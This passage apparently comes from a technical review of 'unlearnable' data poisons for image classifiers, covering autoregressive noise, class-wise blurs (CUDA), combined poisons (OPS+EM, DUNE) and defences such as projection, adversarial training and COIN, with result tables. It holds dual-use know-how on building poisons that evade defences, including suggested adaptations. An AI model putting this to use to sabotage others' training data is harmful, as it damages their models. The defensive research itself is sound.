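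The 75.57% is harder to explain. Hapuarachchi and colleagues ran the published projection code with its default settings, and on the neural tangent generalisation attack their result was about 21 points lower than the 2023 result, so their runs don't generally give projection higher results. Their images may be of a different kind, since they don't say whether their set is targeted or untargeted, and Yu, Zhang and colleagues had made both. Running projection on the published set and a newly generated one, with the same training settings, would show how much of the difference comes from the images.

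TAP may also be unusually sensitive to such details because networks trained on it, like those trained on the neural tangent generalisation attack, still learn a lot about real images. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues refitted the last layer on clean images, a ResNet-18 trained on TAP reached 69.99%, the highest of their 11 poisons, while one trained on REM reached 41.02%. Projection results on REM vary much less, from 25.83% to 34.78% across the same four papers.

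### Adversarial training depends on the radius

In 2023, adversarial training at a radius of 8/255 reached 85.32% accuracy on TAP and 87.07% on REM, a poison that Fu and colleagues had designed to withstand adversarial training. The same training gives 87.16% on clean images, so it removed essentially all the harm from REM. Yu, Wang and colleagues reported similar accuracies of 83.89% on TAP and 86.01% on REM.

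The 2026 results are much weaker for the hardened poisons:

| Poison | ResNet-18, adversarial training (%) | VGG19, adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 82.81 ± 0.37 | 80.97 ± 0.33 |
| SEP | 62.51 ± 1.23 | 75.05 ± 1.09 |
| REM | 59.12 ± 2.40 | 63.54 ± 0.30 |
| SEM | 32.43 ± 1.12 | 65.03 ± 1.17 |

The most likely explanation is a smaller radius. Tao and colleagues proved a guarantee that holds only if the trainer's radius is at least as large as the noise budget, so noise of 8/255 requires a radius of at least 8/255. Hapuarachchi and colleagues used a radius of 4/255 and recovered only 49.51% on REM, although they also used a different network.

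Wang and colleagues ran Tao and colleagues' official code and don't state the radius, but their result on the One-Pixel Shortcut would fit a Euclidean radius of 0.5. If they used that setting throughout, the search could move each colour value by only about 2.3 levels on average. Noise that uses its full 8 levels everywhere has a Euclidean length of 1.74, so the search would fall far short of the clean image. TAP would still recover because it was not hardened against adversarial training.

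If the trainer uses a larger radius for adversarial training, the poisoner can respond with larger noise. *Stable Unlearnable Example* includes tests with noise of 16/255, and the trainer would need a radius of 16/255 to be sure of reaching the clean image. Adversarial training at that radius would reduce accuracy on clean data more than it does at 8/255, but the larger noise would also be easier to see.

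The radius can't explain why accuracy under SEM recovers 33 points less with ResNet-18 than with VGG19. Wang and colleagues used ResNet-18 as the poisoner's network, so the noise may partly depend on how that network processes images. Consistent with this, accuracy without a defence is also lower with ResNet-18 (15.94%) than with VGG19 (35.89%). Against SEM, a trainer might therefore gain more from changing the network than from applying projection.

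## Textures and blurs: poisons with no fixed direction to remove

The linear classifier misses the shortcut in adversarial noise because the shared part of the noise is faint. It finds almost nothing in autoregressive noise and class-wise blurs, however strong they are. There, the label depends on how neighbouring pixels relate to one another, and the same relation can hold among bright or dark pixels anywhere in the image. A linear classifier ties each weight to one position, so it can't express such a relation. A convolutional network learns it easily because it slides small filters across the whole image.

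### A texture that follows a rule

Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, generate noise without training a network or looking at the photographs. An autoregressive (AR) process computes each new value as a weighted sum of earlier ones. The poisoner fills the first two rows and columns of a grid with random numbers, places a window of three by three pixels in the corner, and computes the bottom-right value from the other eight:

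xₜ = β₁xₜ₋₁ + β₂xₜ₋₂ + … + β₈xₜ₋₈.

The window then slides row by row until the grid is full. Each class has its own eight coefficients for each colour, which makes 30 rules for CIFAR-10. The starting numbers are new for every image, so no two bird photographs get the same noise. The poisoner then discards the first four rows and columns and scales the rest to a Euclidean length of 1, or about 4.6 levels per colour value.

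The poisoner finds the coefficients by random search, drawing eight random numbers, rescaling them to add up to one, and rejecting them if the noise grows without limit or looks too much like the noise from rules already chosen. The search for ten classes took about 11 hours on one processor, but the rules also work on other images. With the same ten sets of coefficients, a ResNet-18 reached 11.75% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 11.65% on STL-10 (a collection of larger photographs) and 6.77% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers).

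### A short filter that detects the rule

A single row of pixels and three coefficients are enough to show how this works. Suppose the rules are

birds: xₜ = xₜ₋₁ − xₜ₋₂ + xₜ₋₃

ships: xₜ = 2xₜ₋₁ − 2xₜ₋₂ + xₜ₋₃.

The detector for each rule is a filter made of the rule's coefficients, in the order of the pixels they multiply, followed by −1. The bird filter is (1, −1, 1, −1) and the ship filter is (1, −2, 2, −1). Each filter slides along the row, multiplies four neighbouring values by its four numbers and adds up the products.

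| Noise on | Values | Bird filter gives | Ship filter gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bird | 3, 1, −2, 0, 3, 1, −2, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | −3, 2, 3, −2, −3 |
| Second bird | −3, −1, 2, 0, −3, −1, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3, −2, −3, 2, 3 |
| Ship | 3, 1, −2, −3, −1, 2, 3, 1 | 3, 1, −2, −3, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The two birds carry opposite noise, and the ship's noise starts with the same three numbers as the first bird's. The bird filter still gives zero everywhere on both birds' noise, but not on the ship's. The bird rule sets each new value equal to a weighted sum of earlier values, and the filter computes that sum and subtracts the new value, which leaves zero.

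Sandoval-Segura and colleagues built a small network from such filters and set every weight by hand instead of training it. The network applies the ten filters, replaces negative results with zero, keeps each filter's largest result over the whole image, and subtracts that result from one. The matching filter scores exactly one and the others score less. The network made no mistakes on 5,000 new noise patterns per rule.

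The filters also have two properties that help the shortcut survive in a real photograph. Their weights sum to zero, so they output zero in areas of flat colour. Their response to the noise is also zero, and it stays zero when the noise gets weaker. At half the usual strength, a ResNet-18 trained on AR noise still reached only 14.28% accuracy, compared with 57.48% for Regions-4 and 93.76% for class-wise random noise. Cutout, CutMix and MixUp made no difference at full strength.

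Networks seem to learn the rules rather than particular patterns. In *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets*, a ResNet-18 trained on AR noise classified 100% of test images correctly when they carried noise generated by their own class's rule, and 0% when they carried noise generated by the next class's rule.

Vision transformers are vulnerable too (19.66% accuracy), which surprised the researchers because they had designed the noise to exploit convolution. The transformer they tested may be vulnerable because it starts by applying the same weights to every four-by-four-pixel patch, which is large enough to contain a three-by-three filter.

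### The counterexample to linear separability

The success of AR noise, a fine-textured poison, showed that a poison needn't be linearly separable to work. In 2023, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that logistic regression correctly classified only 39.58% of AR perturbations, compared with 53.88% of clean images and at least 99.93% of the perturbations from each of ten other poisons. They suggest that effective poisons may be better described as simple than as linearly separable, because a tiny convolutional network separates AR noise perfectly.

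The two birds in the example show why a linear classifier fails. Any weighting of the eight positions that raises the bird score of the first lowers that of the second by the same amount. The actual starting numbers are as likely to be positive as negative, so each noise pattern is as likely as its opposite, and the average noise in every class is zero. *LEACE* proves that a linear classifier then can't do better than a constant guess.

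A score of 39.58% is well above the 10% that a constant guess would get, but most of the difference probably comes from memorising labels. A linear classifier with 3,072 weights per class can fit about 28% of 50,000 random labels, by the same estimate as for the neural tangent generalisation attack. Clipping may explain some of the rest, because it leaves only the darkening half of the noise on a white background, and some classes have more white backgrounds than others.

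With the photographs included, the linear classifier can't use the poison. It classified 53.97% of AR-poisoned images correctly, compared with 53.94% of clean ones, and its weights look like those fitted to clean data.

Projection would fail even if the trainer knew the rules. The first two rows and columns of a finished pattern determine all the rest, so each colour has 124 free values. With three colours, the noise for one class can point in any direction within a space of 372 dimensions. Ten classes can need up to 3,720 dimensions, more than the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. Projecting out every direction that the noise might use would therefore leave little or nothing of the photographs.

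### What projection recovers from AR noise

The 2023 figures below are from Sandoval-Segura and colleagues and the 2026 figures from Wang and colleagues.

| | No defence (%) | Projection (%) | Adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 2023 | 13.77 | 13.03 | 84.09 |
| Vision transformer, 2023 | 17.13 | 35.11 | 75.12 |
| ResNet-18, 2026 | 11.68 ± 1.00 | 29.45 ± 3.98 | 83.80 ± 0.63 |
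| VGG19, 2026 | 13.65 ± 1.14 | 15.73 ± 2.45 | 80.39 ± 0.27 |

The first row is what the algebra predicts, because the classifier finds blurred objects, and subtracting these smooth pictures from an image barely affects filters that ignore smooth areas. The gain of almost 18 points with ResNet-18 in 2026 is too large to be variation between runs, and neither paper explains it or the similar gain with the vision transformer. Even with these gains, projection leaves both networks about 40 to 55 points behind adversarial training. Hapuarachchi and colleagues report that their nonlinear transformations more than double projection's accuracy on AR noise.

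Adversarial training works well even when its radius is too small for the guarantee that Tao and colleagues proved. When the noise had length 1, a Euclidean radius of 0.25 gave 57.08% accuracy, and a radius of 0.5 gave 81.27%, about the same as the 81.19% from the same training on clean images. The AR filters depend on an exact relation between nine neighbouring values, so a well-aimed disturbance half as large as the noise may make them unreliable.

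### A separate blur for each class

*CUDA* (Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi, 2023) blurs every image with a small filter that depends on its class, and adds no noise. The name stands for convolution-based unlearnable dataset and is unrelated to the programming platform. For CIFAR-10, each filter is a three-by-three grid with a 1 in a random position and random numbers between 0 and 0.3 in the other eight. Each pixel becomes the sum of itself and its neighbours, weighted by these numbers. The poisoner then divides the image by its largest value to keep it within the normal range. Poisoning the whole dataset takes 10.8 seconds.

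Blurring the training images does little harm unless the blur differs by class. A ResNet-18 reached 90.47% accuracy when trained on images that all had the same blur, but only 18.48% when each class had its own. The network trained on class-wise blurs correctly classified 99.91% of test images when they had their own class's blur, and 2.53% when every class had another class's blur.

The blur changes images much more than other poisons do. *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* reports an average Euclidean length of 6.63, compared with 0.99 for AR noise and 1.72 for Regions-4. A length of 6.63 is about 30 levels per colour value, and people can see the blur. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because the objects remain recognisable and ordinary photographs are often blurred. But a collection in which every image is blurred would look suspicious.

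### Why no constant vector undoes a blur

The filter (0.3, 1, 0.3) blurs a row of five pixels with one bright line, (0, 0, 10, 0, 0), into (0, 3, 10, 3, 0), which adds (0, 3, 0, 3, 0) to the row. If the line were twice as bright, the blur would add twice as much, and if it were one pixel further right, the change would move with it. In an area of flat colour, the filter multiplies every value by 1.6, which the final rescaling can cancel. The change therefore depends on the edges in each photograph, so the same filter changes photographs of two birds in different poses quite differently.

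A blur multiplies the image x by a matrix Aₖ that depends on the class k, so it changes the image by (Aₖ − I)x, which depends on x. The fixed patterns that projection removes well add the same δₖ to every image in class k.

Sadasivan and colleagues analysed an idealised case with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. The clean data form two round clouds of points, centred on μ and −μ. Blurring moves the centres to A₁μ and −A₋₁μ, and also stretches the clouds into different shapes. The best possible boundary between them is

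xᵀ(A₋₁⁻² − A₁⁻²)x + bᵀx + c = 0,

where b is a fixed vector and c a number. If both classes have the same blur, the first term disappears and the boundary is flat, as it is for the clean data. With different blurs, the first term depends on products of pixel values, which a linear classifier can't compute. Projection can remove b, but the clouds keep their different shapes and a nonlinear network can still tell them apart. The same is true of AR noise, where the classes share an average and differ only in how the pixels vary together.

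They also offer a t-SNE plot, which places similar items close together, as evidence that CUDA's changes are not linearly separable. This is weak evidence because linearly separable data can look thoroughly mixed in such a plot, as Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out when discussing another poison. Their own separability tests did not include CUDA.

Projection helps very little. On ResNet-18, Wang and colleagues measured 28.66% ± 2.48 with projection and 25.48% ± 2.21 without a defence, a difference that could be chance. The figures for VGG19 were 30.01% and 26.67%. Li, Wang and colleagues (*Detecting and Corrupting Convolution-based Unlearnable Examples*, 2025) tested four networks once each and found gains of between three and eight points on all of them, so a small benefit is probably real. The linear classifier may be picking up the image borders, which the blur tends to darken,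 perhaps by different amounts in different classes.

Adversarial training also does much worse on CUDA than on AR noise, because the clean original lies far outside any usable radius. Sadasivan and colleagues got their best accuracy, 51.19%, with a Euclidean radius of 0.5. In the ℓ∞ norm, accuracy fell from 44.40% at a radius of 4/255 to 19.32% at 16/255.

### COIN: moving pixels at random

Li and colleagues designed a defence for blurs, called COIN, which makes the blur inconsistent instead of undoing it. For every pixel, COIN draws a random horizontal shift and a random vertical shift, each between −2 and 2 pixels, and takes the colour from the shifted position. If that position falls between pixels, COIN mixes the colours of the four nearest pixels. A horizontal shift of 1.3 alone, for example, takes 70% of the colour from the pixel one step to the right and 30% from the next one.

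A class-wise blur is a reliable clue because it combines neighbouring pixels in the same way throughout every image of the class. COIN makes the combination vary from pixel to pixel and from image to image. The photograph becomes rougher, but its objects stay in place. Larger shifts disrupt the blur more but also damage the objects. COIN uses a range of 2 because it gave the highest average accuracy.

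COIN raised accuracy on CUDA to 71.90% with ResNet-18, and Wang and colleagues later measured 72.02% ± 0.21. Xianlong Wang is an author of both papers, so this isn't an independent replication. Li and colleagues invented two blur poisons, one horizontal and one vertical. COIN reached about 75% on both, while projection reached 45.36% on the horizontal blur and 42.67% on the vertical. On larger photographs, COIN has little advantage over adversarial training. On 100 classes of ImageNet, COIN averaged 37.48% over four networks, and adversarial training reached 36.60%.

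A simpler combination does better. *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* sharpens the training images with slightly random filters, then discards the finest detail by keeping only the lowest 30% of spatial frequencies. A ResNet-18 trained this way reached 78.53% accuracy on CUDA. Random sharpening alone gave about 29%, and discarding fine detail alone gave at most 37.48%. The best share of frequencies to keep differs between datasets, and the paper reports results at the best setting for each, so a trainer without clean test images to find that setting might do somewhat worse.

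COIN is a specialised tool, as its results on other poisons show. These are the 2026 figures for ResNet-18:

| Poison | No defence (%) | Projection (%) | COIN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 25.48 | 28.66 | 72.02 |
| One-Pixel Shortcut | 25.32 | 88.98 | 79.09 |
| Targeted adversarial poisoning | 31.41 | 46.35 | 78.24 |
| AR noise | 11.68 | 29.45 | 33.67 |
| LSP (colour blocks) | 22.73 | 89.73 | 24.68 |
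| Error-minimising noise | 18.26 | 64.37 | 19.49 |
| Game unlearnable example | 11.71 | 88.33 | 18.82 |

Shifts of up to two pixels scatter a single painted dot but leave most of an eight-pixel-wide block intact, which would explain the opposite results on the One-Pixel Shortcut and LSP. The weak result on AR noise is harder to explain, because random shifts should break any exact rule within a three-by-three-pixel window. The textures may also contain broader stripes or patches that survive the shifts.

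Because COIN fails on many poisons, Li and colleagues apply it only after a detector has identified a blur. These blurs darken an image's borders, so the detector adds up the colour values along each of the four borders and feeds the sums to a linear classifier. On mixtures of three blur poisons and three others, it classified 88% to 91% of CIFAR-10 images and more than 99.8% of ImageNet images correctly. That is accurate enough for a trainer who can pool the results from thousands of images. The mixtures contained no clean images, so it is unknown how often the detector would mistake a clean image for a blurred one. A poisoner could probably avoid darkening the borders by extending each photograph slightly before blurring it.

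### Fitting a convolutional model instead

If the linear classifier is the wrong model for these poisons, an obvious next step is to fit a small convolutional network to the poisoned images and remove the features it learns. Nobody appears to have published such a defence. Hapuarachchi and colleagues use ready-made transformations instead of fitting a model of the poison.

The closest attempt is by Sadasivan and colleagues, who tried to break their own poison with deconvolution-based adversarial training. At each step, the trainer looks for the filter for each class that most raises the network's loss, applies it to that class's images, and trains on the result. Accuracy was 39.05%, 46.21% and 38.48% with filters three, five and seven pixels wide, no better than ordinary adversarial training. They conclude that a trainer can't invert the blur without the secret filters or some clean originals.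 But the filters that raise the loss may not be the ones that undo the blur, so the experiment doesn't show that inverting it this way is impossible. *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* treats whether it can be done as an open question.

The trainer might compare the average spectra of the classes. A blur multiplies each spatial frequency in an image by a fixed factor. If clean images of birds and ships contain similar amounts of fine detail on average, most of the difference between their average spectra must come from the filters. The trainer could then adjust each class to a common spectrum. This would also erase some real differences between birds and ships. It would not reveal whether a filter had shifted the image, though random crops should make small shifts harmless.

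The rules that generate AR noise may be easier to find than to use. There are too many directions to remove them all from every image, so the trainer would have to remove only the bird directions from birds and only the ship directions from ships. That would probably fail for the same reasons as subtracting class averages. The trainer might do better to add fresh noise from randomly chosen rules to every training image, so that the textures no longer match the labels.

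## Two shortcuts at once: combined poisons

Every defence covered so far works against some patterns and fails against others. A poisoner can exploit this by putting two patterns that are vulnerable to different defences into the same images. If the trainer removes only one, the network can still learn the other.

Unpoisoned photographs can pose the same problem because they often contain several accidental shortcuts. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2022) reports that reducing a network's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on others.

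### How a second pattern affects the linear classifier

Logistic regression learns from each image in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct class. With ten classes, 1 − p starts at 0.9. Once an easy pattern has raised p to 0.99, the same image changes the correct class's weights 90 times less, so the classifier learns little from a harder pattern in that image. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates this effect in a small neural network. The network used vertical position to separate two classes, but ignored it when trained on data shifted slightly so that horizontal position alone could separate them.

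Adding a second pattern doesn't make a poison harder to project out if each pattern is the same in every image of a class. The sum of the fixed patterns aₖ and bₖ is another fixed pattern, and the ten sums, one per class, still differ along at most nine directions. A combination should therefore resist projection only if part of it varies within a class or the classifier finds the wrong directions.

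### One pixel plus error-minimising noise

The One-Pixel Shortcut (OPS) and error-minimising noise (EM) have opposite weaknesses. Adversarial training defeats EM but not OPS, while Cutout, which blanks out a random square, works much better on OPS. Wu and colleagues therefore painted the OPS pixel onto images that already carried EM. They called the result CIFAR-10-S, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues call it OPS+EM. These are Wu and colleagues' results for ResNet-18:

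| Training method | EM (%) | OPS (%) | OPS+EM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 19.58 | 15.56 | 16.67 |
| Cutout | 25.83 | 61.68 | 24.38 |
| RandAugment and Cutout | 36.26 | 79.70 | 33.85 |
| Adversarial training | 83.02 | 11.08 | 10.61 |
| Adversarial training and Cutout | 84.24 | 24.60 | 23.78 |
| Adversarial training and RandAugment | 85.06 | 44.86 | 46.23 |

Accuracy on the combined poison is usually close to the lower of the accuracies on its two parts. Seven of the nine training methods tested came within 3 points of that lower figure. The exceptions were MixUp and RandAugment used alone, which scored 10 and 12 points lower on the combination than on the harder of its two parts.

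Projection falls much further below that level, at least with ResNet-18. The next figures come from Sandoval-Segura and colleagues:

| Network and poison | No defence (%) | Adversarial training (%) | Projection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, OPS | 15.35 | 11.77 | 87.94 |
| ResNet-18, EM | 24.56 | 85.64 | 65.17 |
| ResNet-18, OPS+EM | 20.11 | 12.22 | 39.43 |
| Vision transformer, OPS | 21.58 | 10.17 | 72.80 |
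| Vision transformer, EM | 25.39 | 75.44 | 60.15 |
| Vision transformer, OPS+EM | 20.73 | 11.79 | 51.94 |

Projection almost completely restores accuracy when the poison is OPS alone, but when EM is added, ResNet-18 reaches only 39.43%, which is 26 points below projection's result on EM alone and 51 below its result on clean images. The vision transformer loses less, finishing 8 points below its result on EM alone. Projection still does far better than adversarial training on both networks. These are single runs, and the 2026 comparison by Wang and colleagues doesn't include OPS+EM.

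### Why the combination is harder than either part

OPS+EM probably combines OPS with sample-wise EM, as Sandoval-Segura and colleagues list it in their tables, although they explain the poor result by describing the EM part as class-wise. Projection almost fully repairs the damage from both OPS and class-wise EM when each is used alone, and the sum of two nearly constant patterns should be about as easy to remove. Sample-wise noise fits the low figure much better.

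The failure isn't due to a lack of linear separability either, because a logistic regression classifies the OPS+EM images with 100% accuracy. The classifier may rely mainly on the pixel and give the noise too little weight. If it ignored the noise entirely, removing the pixel would leave EM at full strength, and accuracy should be near the 24.56% for undefended EM. The actual accuracy is higher than that, but lower than the roughly 65.17% expected if the classifier found the noise as well as it does when there is no pixel.

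Projection may also leave part of the pixel behind. Suppose two numbers describe each image: the strength of the bird pixel and the strength of a noise pattern typical of birds. Every bird has a pixel value of 1, but its noise value is either 0.5 or 1.5, equally often. Other classes have zero for both. The two patterns are equally strong on average, so let the fitted weights for birds be (1, 1). Projection then changes

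(1, 0.5) to (0.25, −0.25) and (1, 1.5) to (−0.25, 0.25).

If the pixel were the only shortcut, the weights would be (1, 0) and nothing of it would remain after projection. Here a quarter of the pixel's strength survives, because one direction can't match two patterns whose ratio changes from image to image. A nonlinear network can recognise a bird by any non-zero remainder, but a second linear classifier would not find the remainders because they average to zero.

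Fitting a new linear classifier to the projected images would help distinguish these explanations. If the new classifier could still detect the noise, the first one had given the noise too little weight.

### How DUNE combines noise with a colour shift

DUNE, the poison that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2026, combines targeted adversarial noise with a change in each class's overall colour. Both parts push an image towards the class three places further down the list. For a true label y among ten classes numbered from zero, the target is

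y* = (y + 3) mod 10.

Targeted adversarial poisoning (TAP) uses the same shift on CIFAR-10. In both methods, the published label stays correct.

The poisoner builds the noise in 30 small steps that make pretrained networks more likely to classify the image as y*, keeping every change within 8 levels. Each step follows the average gradient of five checkpoints of one ResNet-18, much as in self-ensemble protection (SEP).

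The colour part adds the same three numbers to every image in a class, one each for the red, green and blue channels of the whole image. The poisoner chooses these numbers by particle swarm optimisation, which needs no gradients. It starts with ten random candidate shifts, with each number between about −25 and +25 levels. Over ten rounds, each candidate moves partly towards the best shift it has tried and partly towards the best that any candidate has found. The score measures how well a shift pushes 1,000 images of the class towards y* on the five checkpoints, with a penalty for changing the images too visibly.

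The poisoner then adds the noise δₛ and the colour shift δ_c to the original:

x′ = x + δₛ + δ_c.

DUNE's colour shift isn't subject to the 8-level budget. The part of the penalty based on average squared error applies only once the typical change reaches about 25 levels, although two other similarity measures may keep the shift smaller. DUNE can therefore alter images more than most of the poisons it is compared with, so its advantage over them is harder to interpret.

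### Which part defeats which defence

Wang and colleagues tested the two parts separately and together. The table shows their ResNet-18 results with all five checkpoints in use:

| Defence | Noise only (%) | Colour shift only (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.77 | 20.70 | 12.54 |
| Adversarial training | 77.50 | 28.96 | 24.41 |
| Greyscale | 9.82 | 64.44 | 11.85 |
| JPEG compression | 80.65 | 31.93 | 31.18 |
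| COIN (random pixel shifts) | 70.26 | 17.37 | 18.37 |

The noise defeats greyscale conversion, and the colour shift defeats the other three defences. JPEG compression discards fine detail but largely keeps an area's average colour. COIN moves pixels by up to two places, which hardly affects a uniform tint. Greyscale conversion only partly counters the colour poison, because it removes differences in hue but leaves some of the shift in brightness.

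Wang and colleagues' results give little support to their description of DUNE as more than a simple addition of two independent cues. As with OPS+EM, the result for the combination is close to the lower of the two separate results. For DUNE, the difference is at most 5 points in every row and under 3 points on VGG19.

The combined poison is stronger with five checkpoints than with one. With one, accuracy was 26.28% without a defence and 42.54% after JPEG compression. Using all five lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 points across the five rows.

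In another test, Wang and colleagues replaced the colour shift with Regions-4, the poison made of four coloured squares. With JPEG compression, ResNet-18 reached 80.97% accuracy, and they conclude that a low-frequency pattern can't simply replace the colour shift. But without a defence, accuracy was 29.81%, far above the 10.32% that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured for Regions-4 alone. The squares may have been too weak in this combination, so the test doesn't show whether DUNE benefits from uniform colour or from a larger change.

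### Why projection fails against DUNE

Projection gave 12.81% ± 2.52 on ResNet-18, compared with 13.26% ± 1.12 without a defence. On VGG19 it gave 18.10% ± 3.95, compared with 13.23% ± 0.63. The VGG19 gain could be due to chance, and the results with projection are too low to be useful on either network.

The ablation table has no row for projection, so the evidence about which part of DUNE defeats it is indirect. DUNE's noise closely resembles that of SEP, which also defeats projection on both networks. The noise would therefore probably defeat projection even if projection removed the colour shift.

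The colour shift looks like an easier target. Let R, G and B be images that are uniformly 1 in one channel and 0 in the others. The shift for class k is then

δ_c = rₖR + gₖG + bₖB,

so all ten shifts lie in just three directions. The linear classifier might still fail to isolate them, because photographs also differ in overall brightness and tint. To a classifier that looks for dark images, a naturally dark photograph of a ship looks much like one that the poisoner has darkened. Running projection on each part separately would show whether this matters.

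### Defences that work better

ECLIPSE, which cleans images with a diffusion model, was the best single defence that Wang and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10. It reached 57.49% on ResNet-18 and 56.38% on VGG19, compared with 39.84% and 35.83% for the autoencoder method by Yu, Wang and colleagues.

Combining JPEG compression with per-image channel normalisation did better. The normalisation subtracts each channel's average from that channel and divides the result by its spread. If c is the amount the poisoner added to a channel, then

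(x + c) − average(x + c) = x − average(x),

which removes the shift completely. The subtraction is itself an orthogonal projection, along the three directions R, G and B. The trainer doesn't have to find them by fitting a classifier, and can apply the same operation to test images without knowing their classes.

This pair of defences brought ResNet-18 to 67.97% and VGG19 to 65.77%. A similar step in LAB colour space, which separates lightness from hue, gave 56.69% and 56.05% with the same compression, slightly below ECLIPSE. Both pairs reached 78% to 82% on six single poisons, so some of DUNE's effect remains. Clipping may be responsible, because a pixel that is already nearly white can't be shifted up by the full amount. The change is then not uniform, and subtracting the average doesn't cancel it.

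Adding random noise works less well. Wang and colleagues shifted each colour channel by a random amount and added Gaussian noise, but accuracy stayed below 30% on all four networks they tested. Random shifts make the colour clue less reliable without removing it.

DUNE's resistance also depends on the dataset. On 100 classes of ImageNet, adversarial augmentation, which trains on the most damaging of several random alterations, reached 49.22% accuracy against DUNE, close to the 49.80% to 53.40% it reached against four other poisons. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it reached only 19.55% against DUNE.

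### Repeating projection or pairing it with another defence

For a poison with two shortcuts, the projection could be repeated with a newly fitted classifier, as *Null It Out* does for text representations. Nobody appears to have published a test of this on poisoned images. It could help with OPS+EM if the first classifier gives the noise too little weight, because the second classifier could no longer rely on the pixel. It could not remove remainders like those in the two-number example, which average to zero. It would probably still miss DUNE's adversarial noise.

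Tests that pair projection with another defence are also scarce. Yu, Wang and colleagues trained on projected images with strong augmentation and CutMix, but their main comparison covers only one poison at a time. Hapuarachchi and colleagues treat projection as an alternative to their nonlinear transformations and don't combine the two. Wang and colleagues tried pairs of defences against DUNE, but none included projection.

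For OPS+EM, a trainer could convert the images to greyscale and then apply projection. The conversion should remove most of EM's harm, as it does when EM is the only poison, and the painted pixel would still be in a fixed place where a linear classifier could find it. Combining the two steps takes little compute, but apparently no one has tried it.

Newer defences may face the same difficulty with two shortcuts. *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (Dang, Sura and Xiong, 2026) describes a defence that trains a ResNet-18 on the poisoned images and freezes it. The defence then searches for combinations of up to 18 image operations that raise the frozen network's loss, on the assumption that these must disrupt the shortcut. If the network relied on only one of two shortcuts, the search could leave the other untouched. The paper tests the defence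 on six poisons, none of them a combination.

Poisoners can also build the redundancy into a single perturbation. *FUSE* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a noise generator while deleting a random band of spatial frequencies at each step, so that the noise must work through the frequencies that remain. It keeps every change within 8 levels. A poisoner could adapt this method against projection by fitting a linear classifier during training, removing its directions and requiring the remaining noise to keep working.

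## What projection costs when the data are clean

A trainer who collects images from the web usually doesn't know whether anyone has poisoned them. If the images are clean, they contain no shortcut for the linear classifier to find, so projection removes real image content instead. The resulting loss of accuracy is modest on CIFAR-10 but severe on CIFAR-100.

### Clean CIFAR-10

On clean CIFAR-10, the linear classifier's weights look like blurred objects. Projection removes everything those weights respond to, such as a typical colour in a typical place. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that projection lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.37% to 90.16%. Most of the network's accuracy evidently comes from edges, textures and shapes that a linear classifier can't use.

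The vision transformer's clean accuracy fell further, from 84.99% to 74.14%. Projection therefore reduces clean accuracy less than adversarial training does with ResNet-18 (4.21 points against 7.21) but more with the transformer (10.85 against 8.61). The experiments don't explain the difference. The transformer was less accurate to begin with, so it may have relied more on the simple colours and layouts that projection removes.

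In the 2024 repeat by Yu, Wang and colleagues, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 fell 7.79 points, from 94.57% to 86.78%. They combined projection with strong augmentation and CutMix, either of which could have changed the result.

Some of the drop in accuracy on clean data may come from a mismatch between training and test images, if the researchers projected only the training images. If they projected the test images too, the only drop left would be from the image content that projection removes.

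### The collapse on CIFAR-100

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, so projection removes 100 directions from images of the same size. These are Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' results with ResNet-18:

| CIFAR-100 training data | No defence (%) | Adversarial training (%) | Projection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 74.14 | 59.23 | 26.78 |
| Sample-wise error-minimising noise (EM) | 8.11 | 58.29 | 28.44 |
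| Targeted adversarial poisoning (TAP) | 5.93 | 57.60 | 25.24 |
| Class-wise EM | 1.72 | 60.31 | 41.83 |
| Class-wise random noise | 1.30 | 58.83 | 51.23 |

Projection lowers accuracy on clean images by 47 points, three times as much as adversarial training does. It is also 7.60 points behind adversarial training on random noise and 18.48 points behind on class-wise EM, although the paper calls it competitive on the class-wise poisons.

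Surprisingly, projection works better on the class-wise poisons than on clean images. The likely reason is that when a fixed pattern identifies each class, the classifier soon becomes confident and mostly stops learning from the photographs, so the directions that projection removes contain mainly noise. On clean CIFAR-100, the classifier never becomes confident, so it keeps fitting real features, and projection removes them.

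The two sample-wise poisons are broadly consistent with this. On CIFAR-100, a linear classifier fits error-maximising noise, the family that includes TAP, only slightly better than it fits clean images. Its weights should therefore still reflect mainly real content, and accuracy after projection is close to the clean figure. The classifier fits EM almost perfectly, so projection should remove less real content, but on CIFAR-10 it also fails to remove much of EM's harm. These two effects may roughly cancel.

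The 2024 repeat is harder to reconcile with the explanation. Yu, Wang and colleagues measured 33.12% accuracy on projected clean images, down from 77.61% with no defence, and between 29.54% and 34.61% on seven poisons. Accuracy was 34.61% on the colour-block poison LSP and 30.40% on the One-Pixel Shortcut (OPS). Both poisons are close to class-wise, and a linear classifier learns both easily on CIFAR-10, so by that explanation they should have protected real content in the same way as random noise.

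LSP may be an exception. Its blocks are eight pixels wide, so they divide a CIFAR-100 image into 16 squares. Even with three independent colour values per block, the patterns span at most 48 dimensions. Removing the patterns of 100 classes could therefore remove almost every difference in average colour between parts of the image. On CIFAR-10, the projection removes at most nine of these dimensions.

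For OPS, the signal may be too weak to keep the classifier from learning real content. In the earlier calculation, class-wise random noise outweighed the photograph by about seven to one. Painting a mid-grey pixel white shifts it by about 127 levels, only about twice the 64 levels by which a pixel typically varies. A classifier choosing among 100 classes might also need real features in addition to the shortcut. Neither idea has been tested directly, and the 2024 experiments didn't include the two class-wise poisons that produced the reversal.

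### Is it the number of directions or what they contain?

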